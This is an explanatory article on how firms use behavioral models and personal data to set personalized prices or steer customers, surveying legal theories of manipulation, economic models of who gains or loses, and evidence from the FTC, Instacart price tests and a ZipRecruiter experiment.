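# Limits on AI systems that use models of a user's behavior against the user

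## What does it mean to use a model of someone's behavior against them?

A behavioral model, or user model, is a system's predictions of how one person will act, built from data about that person. Companies use these models to try to predict what a customer will click on, how much they will pay, and when they will give up on a complaint. Many uses help the customer. In *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, Hannak, Soeller and colleagues mention a shopper who searches Amazon for "router" and may want either the woodworking tool or the networking device; personalization lets the site make a good guess. A company can also use its predictions to charge the shopper more, or to push them toward a choice that suits the company better than it suits them. Legal scholars have argued since the late 1990s over when this wrongs the customer, and the argument now extends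 to AI assistants, which learn about their users through conversation.

Suppose a video service charges $12 a month, and its software predicts from how one customer has handled other subscriptions that this customer will probably forget to cancel. The service offers that customer alone a free first month, which becomes a paid subscription unless the customer cancels in time. In this example, whose figures are invented, the free month costs the service $15 in license fees, nobody keeps the subscription on purpose, and a person who forgets to cancel pays for five months without watching anything before noticing the charge. Each customer who forgets brings in $60. A customer with an 80% chance of forgetting is worth 0.8 × $60 − $15 = $33 to the service on average. A customer with a 10% chance is worth 0.1 × $60 − $15 = −$9, and gets no offer. The service profits from the trial on average only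 if the customer's chance of forgetting is above 25%.

The case combines a prediction about a particular person, an objective that conflicts with that person's own, and a channel through which the prediction affects them. Here the channel is an offer, but it could also be a price, the timing or wording of a message, or a recommendation. If the service gave everyone the free month, it would still profit from forgetful people, but it would be relying on a common human failing and would need no model of anyone. If it used the same prediction to send a reminder the day before the first charge, the conflict would disappear. If the prediction stayed in a database and changed nothing the customer saw, it might raise a privacy problem, but nobody would yet have used it against the customer.

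The conflict of objectives is the hardest of these to pin down, since every seller wants money and most also want satisfied customers. Calo (2014), in the law review article *Digital Market Manipulation*, treats the combination of systematic personalization and divergent interests as the warning sign. A website that adapts to each visitor's language or eyesight personalizes a great deal but is no cause for concern. By contrast, a home buyer's agent knows how much the buyer can afford and earns a commission that rises with the sale price, while the buyer wants to pay as little as possible. Some jurisdictions therefore hold such agents to a duty of fair dealing toward the buyer, which is similar to the duty of loyalty discussed for AI assistants. Calo concedes that there are borderline cases. People disagree, for instance, about whether an advertisement matched to someone's tastes serves that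 person or only the advertiser.

### What the model predicts

A behavioral model can be an explicit profile, such as a database entry that puts a customer's chance of forgetting at 80%. It can also be a pattern that an AI model has learned from past transactions and no employee has written down or labeled. Calo points out that a firm can profit from a pattern without knowing why it holds. For example, if people turn out to pay more for silver jewelry after a power outage, a jeweler can raise prices after outages. So a company can exploit a customer's weakness without anyone there having identified it.

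One of the two predictions that matter most to a seller is willingness to pay, the highest price at which a person would still buy. Calo imagines a florist that raises the price of a bouquet because it knows from its data that the buyer has just had a fight with a spouse. The flowers are worth more to the buyer that evening, so paying the higher price is not a mistake.

The other is a behavioral bias, a systematic error in judgment or choice, such as forgetting to cancel or underestimating future fees. Subscriptions that continue until the customer objects rely on status quo bias, the tendency to leave things as they are. A price of $9.99 works on shoppers in general and requires no data about any of them. But while biases are common, they vary from person to person. Calo notes that anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate, may be strong in one person and absent in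 another. This variation makes a model of an individual useful.

Predictions of what a person values and predictions of their mistakes can be hard to tell apart. A person may be willing to pay $80 for a gadget because it is worth that much to them or because they overrate it, and the economics of a personalized price look quite different in the two cases.

### Personalized prices and their neighbors

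Personalized pricing means using data about a person or a narrow group to set the price they are charged. *Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era* (Gonzaga, 2018), a background note for the OECD, starts from a 2013 definition by Britain's former Office of Fair Trading, in which a business uses information "observed, volunteered, inferred, or collected" about consumers to charge them different prices based on what it thinks they are willing to pay. The price depends on that estimate but need not equal it. Charging every buyer exactly what they are willing to pay is called perfect or first-degree price discrimination, and economists treat it as a theoretical benchmark. It would require the seller to observe every relevant difference between buyers. In practice, sellers charge a share of what they believe the buyer would pay, or sort buyers into groups.

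Gonzaga complains that people often confuse personalized pricing with other practices. Slides under the same title by Capobianco (2021), also of the OECD, list several that fall outside the term, among them targeted advertising. A hotel room that usually costs $200 shows how the main ones differ:

- The hotel charges one guest $230 because that guest's past bookings suggest they will pay it. This is personalized pricing.
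- The hotel charges everyone $230 tonight because a conference has filled the city. This is dynamic pricing: the price moves with supply and demand, and at any moment it is the same for all.
- The hotel shows $230 to a random half of its visitors and $200 to the rest, to see how many still book. This is a price test, one form of what the industry calls A/B testing.
- A booking site leaves the room at $200 but moves a $300 room to the top of one visitor's list. This is steering, which covers any attempt to change which option a person picks by choosing what to show, ask, stress or leave out.

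According to Hannak and colleagues, the travel site Orbitz once steered customers this way by ranking more expensive hotels higher for people who searched from Apple computers in some locations. It dropped the practice after a month. The ranking had an effect because customers tend to buy what appears near the top of a list. Since the price of each room stayed the same, a law that covers only prices would not apply to this practice.

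Shoppers can also mistake random price tests for profiling. Two shoppers who see different prices will naturally suspect that the shop has profiled them, but it may have assigned them to different test groups at random. Stock changes and out-of-sync data centers produce price differences too. Hannak and colleagues therefore ran pairs of identically configured accounts alongside the accounts they wanted to compare. Any difference within an identical pair could only be noise, so they counted personalization only where accounts that differed in some feature, such as the browser, diverged more than the identical pair did. Without such a control, a few screenshots are weak evidence of personalization. Still, a random test can be a step toward personalized prices, since the results show the seller which kinds of customers kept buying at the higher price.

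### From market manipulation to digital market manipulation

The legal argument starts with *Taking Behavioralism Seriously* (Hanson and Kysar, 1999). Psychologists had shown that people err in predictable ways, and the legal scholars who were starting to use these findings tended to treat each bias as fixed, something for regulators to work around. If people underrate a danger, for example, a regulator can require a more vivid warning label. Hanson and Kysar replied that manufacturers respond to the same biases and gain when buyers think a product is safer than it is. Whatever the label says, advertising, promotion and pricing also shape what buyers believe. Because biases are predictable enough for economists to model, sellers can exploit them. Hanson and Kysar called this practice market manipulation, and defined manipulation as the use of cognitive biases to influence people's perceptions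 and, through them, their behavior. They thought competition would make it inevitable, since a firm that held back would lose ground to firms that did not.

In a companion article of the same year, Hanson and Kysar (1999) gathered evidence from marketing research, supermarkets, gas stations and especially the cigarette industry. The practices they described worked mostly on large groups of people. Fifteen years later, Calo extended the idea to individual customers. Calo describes market manipulation as "nudging for profit". A nudge changes how a choice is presented in a way that shifts behavior without removing options or much altering what they cost. People now shop through devices and pages that somebody else designed, so a firm can record what each customer does, rearrange the page for each of them, and choose when to make an offer.

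Calo also sketched how a firm could find customers' weak points. It would model what a customer acting in their own interest would do, search millions of transactions for departures from that model, note the circumstances, and wait for them to recur. Building the model is hard because sensible behavior differs from person to person (a young investor can reasonably take more risk than an old one). A firm could instead look for any unusual behavior that happened to be profitable for it. Calo also describes persuasion profiling, in which a firm advertises the same product differently to different customers. It might advertise toothpaste as a best seller to a customer who follows the crowd, and use "while supplies last" for one who fears missing out.

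Calo admitted that the article was partly speculation, so it is better evidence of what firms could do than of what they were doing in 2014. In a published response, Vladeck accepted the main thesis but expected some of the risks to be milder than Calo feared. He also thought regulators could act against some of the worst abuses with powers they already had.

### What "against" means

People object to these practices for different reasons. Some say that the user ends up worse off, some that the user would object if told, and others that the influence bypasses the user's judgment. Each objection can serve as a test of whether a model is being used against the user, but each test has its own problems.

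Whether an offer leaves someone worse off depends on when one judges it and what one compares it with. Suppose the customer with the 80% chance of forgetting values the free month at $10. When the service makes the offer, accepting it is worth $10 − 0.8 × $60 = −$38 to them on average. Yet one in five such customers remembers to cancel and ends up $10 ahead. To see how the comparison matters, suppose the florist's bouquet normally costs $40, the buyer would pay up to $70 after the fight, and the florist charges $50. The buyer is $20 better off than with no flowers and $10 worse off than at the usual price.

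One test is whether the user would object if told how the model was being used, which leaves the judgment to the user. Calo counts it as a harm when a firm uses a person's information to persuade them in a way they would find objectionable if they knew of it. Surveys can measure such objections, at least roughly. In the OECD's *The effects of online disclosure about personalised pricing on consumers* (2021), a laboratory experiment in Ireland and Chile, participants on average called personalized pricing unfair and wanted it prohibited. But the experiment's disclosures did little to help participants recognize or understand a personalized price, so it is doubtful that "if told" has one clear meaning. People may also object to a practice that saves them money.

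Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give the fullest account of bypassed judgment in *Online Manipulation*, which defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. Persuasion openly offers reasons or incentives, and coercion removes every acceptable option but one, but in both cases the person understands what is happening and decides accordingly. Manipulation interferes with the decision-making process, usually by exploiting a weakness. It doesn't require a lie, since a true statement at the right moment can be enough. In their view, influence is more worrying the more closely it targets one person's weaknesses, though only hiddenness is strictly necessary for manipulation. A companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), treats financial loss as less serious than harm to autonomy, a person's capacity to make their own decisions.

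"Hidden" needs careful definition, because nobody knows everything that affects their choices. For Susser and colleagues, an influence is also hidden when it defeats assumptions that people can usually rely on. Smokers who see a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet know roughly why it is there. If they learned that the alcohol industry had paid officials to put it there so that smokers would take up drinking instead, they would rightly feel manipulated. The free trial fits this account because the customer can read every term of the offer and still assume that the service hopes they will like the programs. In fact, the service chose that customer because it expects them to forget to cancel.

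Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, denies that manipulation has to be hidden. One of Klenk's examples is an online marketing expert who has no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how and why they reach her and tries to ignore them, but still starts to doubt her decision. Klenk thinks she is clearly being manipulated. The view that manipulation must be hidden implies that the advertiser's conduct stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it, which Klenk finds perverse. That view shifts responsibility onto the target and encourages governments to educate the public when they should restrain the firms.

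Susser and colleagues had already responded to older examples of this sort, such as the open guilt trip. They argued that if the person knows what is happening, either the pressure is irresistible and amounts to coercion, or the person has simply acted on bad reasons. Neither description fits the marketing expert well. Baby advertisements do not coerce anyone, and saying that she acted on bad reasons ignores the advertiser's role in supplying them. Susser and colleagues have a better defense in their notion of a manipulative practice, a strategy that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Because this definition concerns the firm's strategy, the practice can still be manipulative when one customer notices it. However, the definition does not cover a firm that tells everybody what it is doing.

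Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the influencer wants a certain response and does not care whether the method shows the other person any reasons they may have for giving it. This definition is easier to apply when software makes the choices. Susser and colleagues require that someone intend the influence to be hidden, and a system that has merely learned which offers make money may involve no such intention. Indifference to the customer's reasons is much easier to find there. The two definitions also differ on disclosure. If the video service announced that it gives free trials to people it expects to forget to cancel, and customers understood the announcement, the influence would no longer be hidden, but it could be just as careless.

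The tests give the same result for the free trial as the service actually runs it, but different results for a case that Susser and colleagues use for another purpose. In that case, you love martinis but worry about your weight, and you agree that you should not spend the evening drinking. Your friends know this and quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them. You stay sober and are better off by your own account, but your friends have steered your decision without your knowledge. Susser and colleagues expect that you would feel manipulated if you found out, though plenty of people would thank their friends.

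Suppose instead that the florist says openly that the price is $50 tonight because of the quarrel. On the hidden-influence account, this isn't manipulation, because nothing is hidden and the buyer can weigh the price like any other. Most buyers would still object. The florist has left them worse off if the fair comparison is the $40 that other customers pay, but not if it is an evening without flowers.

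## When does a personalized price hurt the buyer?

Whether the florist's $50 price left the buyer worse off depends on what it is compared with. Economists usually compare a personalized price with the single price the same seller would otherwise charge everyone. They measure the buyer's gain as consumer surplus, which is what the good is worth to the buyer minus the price, and the seller's gain as the price minus the cost. The sum is total surplus, which rises with every sale of a good that is worth more to the buyer than it cost to make.

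Suppose a seller has a unit cost of $10 and two customers, Ann and Ben, who cannot buy from anyone else. The seller knows the most that each would pay. The table shows the effect of switching from the most profitable single price to personalized prices in three versions of this market.

| | 1. Both already buy | 2. Ben goes without | 3. Ben is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann would pay | $45 | $60 | $60 |
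| Ben would pay | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Worth of the good to Ben | $30 | $30 | $5 |
| Best single price | $30 | $60 | $60 |
| Change for Ann | −$15 | 0 | 0 |
| Change for Ben | 0 | 0 | −$25 |
| Change for the seller | +$15 | +$20 | +$20 |
| Change in total surplus | 0 | +$20 | −$5 |

If Ann would pay up to $45, the most profitable single price is $30. Both customers buy at that price, and the profit is 2 × ($30 − $10) = $40, against $35 from selling to Ann alone at $45. With personalized prices of $45 and $30, both customers still buy the same goods, but Ann pays the seller $15 more.

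If Ann would pay $60, the seller makes more by charging $60 and selling only to her, for a profit of $50, than by charging $30 and selling to both, for a profit of $40. Ben goes without, even though the good is worth more to him than it costs to make. A personalized price of $30 lets him buy and creates $20 of surplus, but all of it goes to the seller because Ben pays exactly what the good is worth to him. If the seller underestimated Ben's limit and charged him $25, Ben would gain $5 and nobody would be worse off than under a single price of $60.

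In the third version, Ben would still pay $30 for the product, but it is worth only $5 to him. The $25 difference is his misperception, the gap between what a buyer thinks a product is worth to them and what it is actually worth to them. At the single price of $60, this mistake cost Ben nothing because he did not buy. At the personalized price of $30, he buys and loses $25. The seller gains only $20, and the other $5 is lost because the product costs $10 to make but is worth only $5 to Ben.

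The seller can tell from its data that Ben would pay $30, but not whether he is mistaken, so its pricing software would make him the same offer and record the same profit either way. Evidence of the mistake might turn up later, for example if Ben never uses what he bought.

### How the seller sorts its customers

When a seller prices by group, who gains depends on how it sorts its customers. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, studied every possible sorting for a single seller whose buyers know what the good is worth to them. Buyers as a group cannot lose, since nobody knowingly pays more than the good is worth to them. The seller cannot earn less than it would from the best single price, since it could ignore the data. The combined gains of buyers and seller cannot exceed the value of all worthwhile sales. Bergemann and colleagues proved that any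 division of the gains within these limits can result from some sorting.

If Ann would pay $45, no sorting can help buyers as a group. All worthwhile sales together create $55 of surplus and the seller earns at least $40, which leaves buyers at most the $15 they already get under the single price. If Ann would pay $60, worthwhile sales create $70 of surplus and the seller earns at least $50, so sorting could give buyers up to $20, compared with nothing under the single price.

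They get the $20 only if the seller's groups are mixed in the right proportion. With 30 customers like Ann, who would pay $60, and 30 like Ben, who would pay $30, the seller could put all the Bens and 20 of the Anns in one group and the remaining 10 Anns in another. In the mixed group, a price of $30 earns a profit of 50 × $20 = $1,000, and a price of $60 earns 20 × $50 = $1,000. The two prices are equally profitable, and with one fewer Ann in the group, $30 would be more profitable. At $30, the 20 Anns save $30 each, or $600 in all, while the seller's total profit stays at the $1,500 it earned from the single price. The Bens gain nothing, because they pay the most they were willing to pay.

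Sorting buyers into groups can also leave them worse off without benefiting the seller. Suppose a product costs the seller $10 per unit, 40 Anns would each pay up to $45 for it, and 40 Bens would each pay up to $30. Charging everyone $30 earns a profit of $1,600. If the seller instead groups all the Anns with 30 of the Bens, prices of $30 and $45 both earn $1,400 from that group. If the seller picks $45, those 30 Bens stop buying and each Ann pays $15 more. The other 10 Bens still pay $30, so the seller's total profit remains $1,600.

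A seller with full data has no reason to keep the mixed groups that help buyers. In the example with 60 customers, it would earn $2,100 by distinguishing every Ann from every Ben. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that an internet company might hold the data and, perhaps under pressure from regulators, release only part of it to sellers to help consumers. But the company would have to split people who value the good at the same amount into different groups at random, and customers would still have a reason to disguise what they would pay.

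In that theory a seller can learn buyers' values perfectly. *Good Data and Bad Data* (Farboodi, Haghpanah and Shourideh, 2025) assumes instead that even a complete profile leaves some doubt about what a person will pay. It examines when more data always helps or always harms, however much the seller already knows. More data always lowers both consumer surplus and total surplus in one common family of markets, where the groups' demand curves are shifted or stretched versions of one curve. The values behind that curve must follow a log-concave distribution, a class that includes the normal and the uniform. The groups must also be similar enough that the best price for one would attract some buyers, but not all, in another. The economist Arthur Pigou found the same effect in 1920 for straight-line demand curves, where separate prices leave the number of sales unchanged but move some units from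 people who value them more to people who value them less.

Regulators do not see a real market's demand curve, but *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) shows that prices and quantities before and after a seller personalizes its prices are sometimes enough to tell whether buyers gained. The result assumes a single profit-maximizing seller and unchanged underlying demand. Suppose an app costs nothing to copy and sells 100 copies at $10. The seller then sorts its customers into two groups and sells 90 copies at $8 to one and 30 at $12 to the other. At most 35 people in the high-price group can have been willing to pay $10. If there had been more, a single price of $8 would have sold over 125 copies and earned more than the $1,000 the seller made at $10, so it would not have chosen $10. At least 65 of the original buyers therefore save $2 each, or $130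 in total, while at most 35 lose up to $2 each, or $70. Buyers as a group gained at least $60, and the exact formula puts the minimum at about $64.50.

This calculation measures the value people get by what they will pay. If many of the 90 were mistaken in the way Ben was, the prices and quantities would be the same, but the apparent gain could be a loss.

### When buyers overrate the good

*Algorithmic Price Discrimination* (Bar-Gill, 2019) drops the assumption that buyers judge value correctly. In one example, two people would get the same benefit from a health club, and both would go at most once a month. One of them knows this, but the other expects to go every week, is willing to pay more for membership, and so gets a higher personalized price.

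In Bar-Gill's main model, a single seller charges each buyer their full willingness to pay, and buyers overestimate the good's value by similar amounts. They would break even if they judged the value correctly, but instead each loses the amount of the overestimate to the seller. Total surplus can rise or fall, because personalized prices bring in people whom a single price for everyone would exclude, and the good is worth more than its cost to some of them and less to others. If the overestimates are so large that even the single price would draw in people for whom the good is worth less than its cost, personalized prices add more of these wasteful sales.

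Bar-Gill points out that the seller needs to know only the most a buyer would pay, not how much of that amount comes from misjudging the product's value. Underestimates are less worrying because a buyer who undervalues a product will refuse to pay its full worth, so even a perfectly informed seller has to leave them some gain. Bar-Gill expects overestimates to be more common, because sellers profit from encouraging them and from correcting underestimates.

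People also misjudge what they will pay. In another of Bar-Gill's examples, a credit card is worth $60 to a customer and has an annual fee of $50. The customer expects never to pay late, but pays late twice and is charged $25 each time. Instead of gaining $10 from the card, the customer loses $40.

### When buyers underestimate a fee

A fee that customers do not expect gives the seller a different problem, because knowing that a customer will pay it does not make that customer willing to pay more up front. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) uses the example of a bank that charges an account fee and an overdraft fee. If some customers instead overdraw more than others because they value the convenience, a bank that can identify them will cut their overdraft fee to zero and charge them more for the account. They may pay more overall, but the fee no longer deters them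 from useful overdrafts.

Customers who overdraw more by mistake would refuse a high account fee, because they don't expect to use overdrafts so much. The bank can therefore profit from the mistake only through the overdraft fee. Raising that fee makes the account less attractive and forces the bank to lower the account fee, but the trade is worth more to the bank the surer it is that the customer is naive.

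In a numerical example from Heidhues and Kőszegi, a bank has no competitors and a quarter of its customers are naive. If the bank cannot tell customers apart, it charges $0.50 per dollar overdrawn, and each naive customer ends up $1 worse off than without an account. If it can recognize naive customers, it charges them $2 per dollar overdrawn, and each ends up $4 worse off. Sophisticated customers, who predict their overdrafts correctly, break even in both cases.

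Banks compete on the account fee, which customers compare, and not on the overdraft fee, so competition does not remove this harm. When competing banks cannot tell customers apart, they use the profit from naive customers to lower the account fee for everyone. Sophisticated customers lose that subsidy once banks can identify them. In the same example under perfect competition, banks' ability to tell customers apart reduces a sophisticated customer's gain from having an account from $5.125 to $5, and a naive customer's from $4.125 to $3. Both kinds of customer are worse off, and the banks make no extra profit.

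Heidhues and Kőszegi prove that sorting customers by naivety never helps some people without hurting others. Under monopoly, if the sorting changes anything, the only customers who lose are the naive ones in the group the firm has marked as more naive. Under imperfect competition, sophisticated customers in the group marked as less naive always lose. Naive customers can lose or gain, since they pay higher hidden fees but no longer subsidize everyone else. More recently, *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (2026) models contracts with people who fail to follow their own plans and finds that only the naive lose.

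The effect of sorting customers by naivety on total surplus depends on what firms do to collect hidden fees and which customers that affects. Lenders who hope to collect interest that borrowers don't expect to pay lend too much to everyone, and sorting lowers total surplus in that market under standard assumptions about borrowers. High overage charges lead careful phone customers to skip useful calls. A phone company that could identify those customers perfectly would drop the charge for them and end the waste. A car dealer who sells useless rust-proofing will offer it to every customer, so data on who is naive doesn't change total surplus.

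### When a platform chooses what to show

A platform can also profit from a user's mistake by steering the user toward particular products. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that offers a user one product at a time, each either good or bad. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that using them reveals nothing wrong at first. One of the paper's examples is mobile games that let beginners win easily. The gloss wears off over time, after which the user eventually discovers that the product is bad. The platform uses data on similar users to identify the glossy products. The user knows that such products exist but doesn't realize that the platform can identify them, and so infers nothing about a product's quality from the platform's decision to offer it.

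The platform always charges the user's current estimate of the product's value. If the user thinks a product has a 60% chance of being worth $1 and is otherwise worth nothing, the price is $0.60. That price is fair on average as long as the platform knows no more than the user. Once the platform can identify glossy products, it has a reason to offer them. No bad news arrives for a while, so the user grows more confident and the price can climb to $0.80 for a product worth nothing. The platform also has a reason to avoid glossy products, since the user will stop paying after discovering that the product is worthless.

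Acemoglu and colleagues show that the platform's data can help or hurt users, depending on how quickly gloss fades. If it fades fast enough, the platform earns more by guiding people to good products, and users are better off. If it lasts long enough, users lose, and a larger catalog can add to the harm because the platform has more chances to find a glossy product that the user considers about as promising as the rest. The result depends on users not knowing what the platform knows. If they took any unexpected offer as a sign of manipulation, the platform could be unable to use its information at all.

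### The case for personalized prices

The best argument for personalized prices, when buyers understand what they are buying, is that competition can keep those prices low. Suppose Ann values one shop's product at $45 and a rival's at $40, and each costs $10 to supply. If both shops can make her a personal offer, the rival will go as low as $10, which would give her a gain of $30. The first shop has to match that gain, so it can charge at most $15. But if the rival's product is worth only $12 to her, the rival can offer her a gain of at most $2, and the first shop can charge $43.

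Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, found a similar divide in a general model of competing firms. Personalized pricing lowers profits and benefits consumers when nearly everyone in a market buys, which tends to happen when costs are low or there are many firms. When many people do not buy, it raises profits and harms consumers. In a 2022 draft, Rhodes and Zhou wrote that consumers also gain if firms can freely enter the market, because personalized pricing then attracts the number of firms that is best for society.

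The trade association CCIA, which represents computer and communications companies, applies this result to groceries because nearly everyone buys them. That satisfies one condition, but Rhodes and Zhou also found that consumers can be worse off when only some firms have the data than when all or none do. This may be the case in groceries, where a large chain with a loyalty program may compete with small stores that have no such records. Consumers can also be worse off when rivals have equally good data but similar algorithms. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) models two competing firms and finds that consumer welfare falls as their algorithms' predictions become more correlated, because the firms more often offer a customer the same price.

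Another argument is that personalized prices help poorer buyers, as student discounts do. In the example with a single $60 price, Ben may be able to afford only $30 for something that would do him $50 worth of good. A personalized price of $30 would then leave him $20 better off. Bar-Gill accepts that the practice can shift resources toward the poor when willingness to pay rises with wealth. The extra profit can also make a service viable. For example, a doctor might move to a small town only if some patients pay more than others. But *Personalised Pricing* (2025) cautions that total welfare rises only if the seller reaches many people who did not buy before, and that finer personalization generally shifts welfare from consumers to suppliers.

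The argument fails when the price depends on something other than wealth. Someone may pay more because they have no time to compare offers, or because they misjudge a fee. Heidhues and Kőszegi note that people who make financial mistakes have lower incomes than average, so prices based on those mistakes tend to take money from poorer people. Bar-Gill considers prices based on the cost of serving someone much less objectionable. For example, a lender that uses data to recognize a reliable borrower can charge that person less.

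Data could also help correct buyers' mistakes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a monopolist whose customers misjudge their own tastes. These customers end up with products that are too expensive for the benefit they get, and their misjudgment never raises total welfare, so accurate information would help. In Bar-Gill's model, however, a monopolist that charges a single price sells too little, and moderate overestimates of a product's value can bring sales closer to the efficient level.

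A seller has more reason to correct a buyer who undervalues a good than one who overvalues it. If Ben thought a good worth $30 to him was worth only $15, the seller could raise its profit from $5 to $20 by explaining the good's merits. If he thought a good worth $5 to him was worth $30, the seller would lose a $20 profit by telling him the truth. The seller may still tell him if he would soon find out and stop buying, which is when Acemoglu and colleagues expect data to help users. A competitor may also tell him first. Bar-Gill proposes requiring sellers to tell each customer what the product is worth to that customer. However, sellers may not have this information, since they have a strong incentive to learn what a person will pay but much less reason to learn how much of that amount is due to a mistake.

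## How often do sellers set prices from personal data, and who pays more?

Nobody outside the companies knows how often sellers set prices from personal data. Researchers have found plenty of software that can do it, and many cases of people seeing different prices for the same thing. But they have rarely been able to show that personal data caused the differences.

The broadest evidence from inside the industry comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States. In July 2024, it ordered eight companies that supply pricing tools to provide information about what it calls surveillance pricing. The FTC (2025) published staff summaries the following January, based on documents from six of the companies: Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey and the software firms Revionics, Bloomreach and PROS.

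Some pricing tools use pooled sales data to set prices for a group of stores. Others use one person's browsing and purchases to decide whether to offer that person a discount. Possible inputs include location, device, past purchases, items left in a cart, how far someone scrolls down a page and how much of a video they watch. Some tools can combine these with data from outside brokers into a profile tied to a browser cookie or an email address. The profile might label a shopper who sorts products by lowest price as short of money.

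The six firms had at least 250 clients between them, including grocers, clothing retailers and online casinos. This is not a count of companies that personalize prices, because some clients sell only to other businesses, and some of the tools set prices by store or rank search results. Some of the firms objected that their tools were not designed or used to set individual prices. The most striking examples in the summaries, such as a new parent who sees the expensive baby thermometers first, are hypothetical. Several firms said their tools raised clients' revenue by 2–5%, but the summaries do not separate the effect of personal data from the effect of better pricing in general.

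FTC staff wrote only that their work on how the tools affect the prices people pay was still underway. Ferguson (2025), one of two commissioners who voted against publication, complained that the majority had rushed out findings from a couple of months of documents. The agency also asked the public for evidence, but Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that it closed the request without explanation.

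Consumer Reports' *Surveillance Pricing* (2026) describes how the supermarket chain Kroger infers the age, income and household size of its loyalty program members, and even their interest in going on a cruise. Kroger could base prices on these guesses, but detailed profiles don't prove that a company personalizes its prices. To find out, somebody has to compare the prices different customers see.

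### The Instacart tests

In September 2025, three nonprofits compared the prices that volunteers saw on the grocery delivery platform Instacart. *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes the study, which the think tank Groundwork Collaborative ran with Consumer Reports and the news organization More Perfect Union. They recruited volunteers mostly by emailing Consumer Reports members who had helped with earlier research, and through social media. In four tests over video calls and one in a conference room, volunteers opened Instacart together, picked the same store, put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts and took screenshots of the prices. Of the 437 people who sent in prices, the analysis covers only 193, because many submissions had missing items or the wrong package size.

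About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington, D.C., had five prices between $3.99 and $4.79. Basket totals varied less, by about 7% on average, partly because a shopper with a high price for one item could have a low price for another.

Groundwork Collaborative estimated that the 7% difference could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. That is roughly how much more a family would pay if it always got the most expensive basket instead of the cheapest. Most families would lose much less, especially if they got higher prices on some products and lower prices on others.

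The price differences probably came from random tests. The researchers found no meaningful differences by age, race, gender, income or, for some of the stores, how often people had used Instacart. Shoppers also fell into distinct groups (seven at a Target in Saint Paul), and everyone in a group saw the same prices for all items, as expected if Instacart had assigned them to test groups. Instacart said that it assigned customers at random and used no personal or demographic data. Still, 193 shoppers across five stores are too few to rule out a small effect of income, and the researchers could not see most of Instacart's data on its users.

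In 2022 Instacart bought Eversight, whose pricing software could, by Instacart's own description, take account of a shopper's age, household income and purchase history. Instacart also told the researchers that brands advertising on its platform may use behavioral data to decide on discounts. Stores did not always control the price tests. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart, which then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and had been testing how much to add to them.

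On December 22, 2025, Instacart ended all tests that showed customers different prices for the same item at the same store. Retailers can still charge different prices at different stores, and promotions and discounts continue.

### From random prices to personal ones

A seller can test random prices on its customers, then use the results and what it knows about each customer to predict who would pay more. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, did this with ZipRecruiter, an online recruiting service that then charged small businesses $99 a month.

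In August and September 2015, ZipRecruiter showed each of 7,867 potential customers who reached its payment page a price picked at random from ten between $19 and $399. At $99, 24% subscribed, compared with 11% at $399. Before seeing the price, they had answered questions about their business and the job they wanted to fill, such as the job's location, category and benefits. Dubé and Misra turned the answers into 133 variables and estimated how the chance of subscribing changed with price for each kind of customer. Their method drops variables that add little and averages over many versions of the model to allow for uncertainty.

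An extra customer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing to serve, so its most profitable price for each customer is the one with the highest expected revenue, which is the price times the chance of a sale. In an invented example, a customer has a 20% chance of subscribing at $200 and a 12% chance at $300. Expected revenue is $40 at the lower price and $36 at the higher one, so ZipRecruiter would offer $200. If the chance at $300 were 16%, expected revenue at that price would be $48, and ZipRecruiter would offer $300.

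The table shows the model's predictions for the most profitable single price and for personalized prices, with and without an upper limit. The dollar amounts in the last two rows are averages over everyone who reached the payment page, including those who did not subscribe.

| | Best single price | Personalized | Personalized, at most $499 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $327 | $126 to $6,292 | $126 to $499 |
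| Revenue per potential customer | $39.01 | $46.57 | $42.21 |
| Consumer surplus per potential customer | $95.22 | $71.41 | $93.28 |

With no upper limit on personalized prices, 63% of customers would pay less than the single price of $327, but total consumer surplus would fall by 25% because the rest would face much higher prices. Customers would lose about $24 each on average, while ZipRecruiter would gain less than $8 per customer. About a quarter of the personalized prices were above $399, the highest price in the experiment, so the estimated loss depends partly on how the model extrapolates to untested prices. ZipRecruiter's managers were unwilling to charge more than $499. With that limit, consumer surplus would fall by only 2%, and revenue would be 8% higher than under the single price.

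The 63% who "pay less" would do so only compared with $327, a price ZipRecruiter had never charged. Every personalized price in the model was above the $99 that customers were paying. Dubé and Misra defend the comparison by arguing that ZipRecruiter would eventually have found out that it was charging too little. In the published article, raising the single price from $99 to $327 increases profits by 55%, and personalization adds another 19%. Consumer Reports has since attributed the 55% to personalization, writing that it could raise profits by that much while lowering prices for most customers.

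A second experiment that autumn tested the predictions on new customers. Average revenue per potential customer was $22.57 at $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personalized prices of up to $499. The advantage of personalized prices over $249 was close to what the model predicted, though it could have been due to chance (p = 0.069). The experiment could confirm the predictions about sales and revenue but not consumer surplus, which can't be observed directly and remains an estimate. ZipRecruiter raised its single price to $249 and kept it there until at least May 2021.

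Dubé and Misra also calculated what would happen if the law barred ZipRecruiter from using certain kinds of information to set prices. Customers always did worse than under the $327 price, and in several cases they did worse than if ZipRecruiter had used all the data. Bergemann and colleagues had shown that this was possible in theory.

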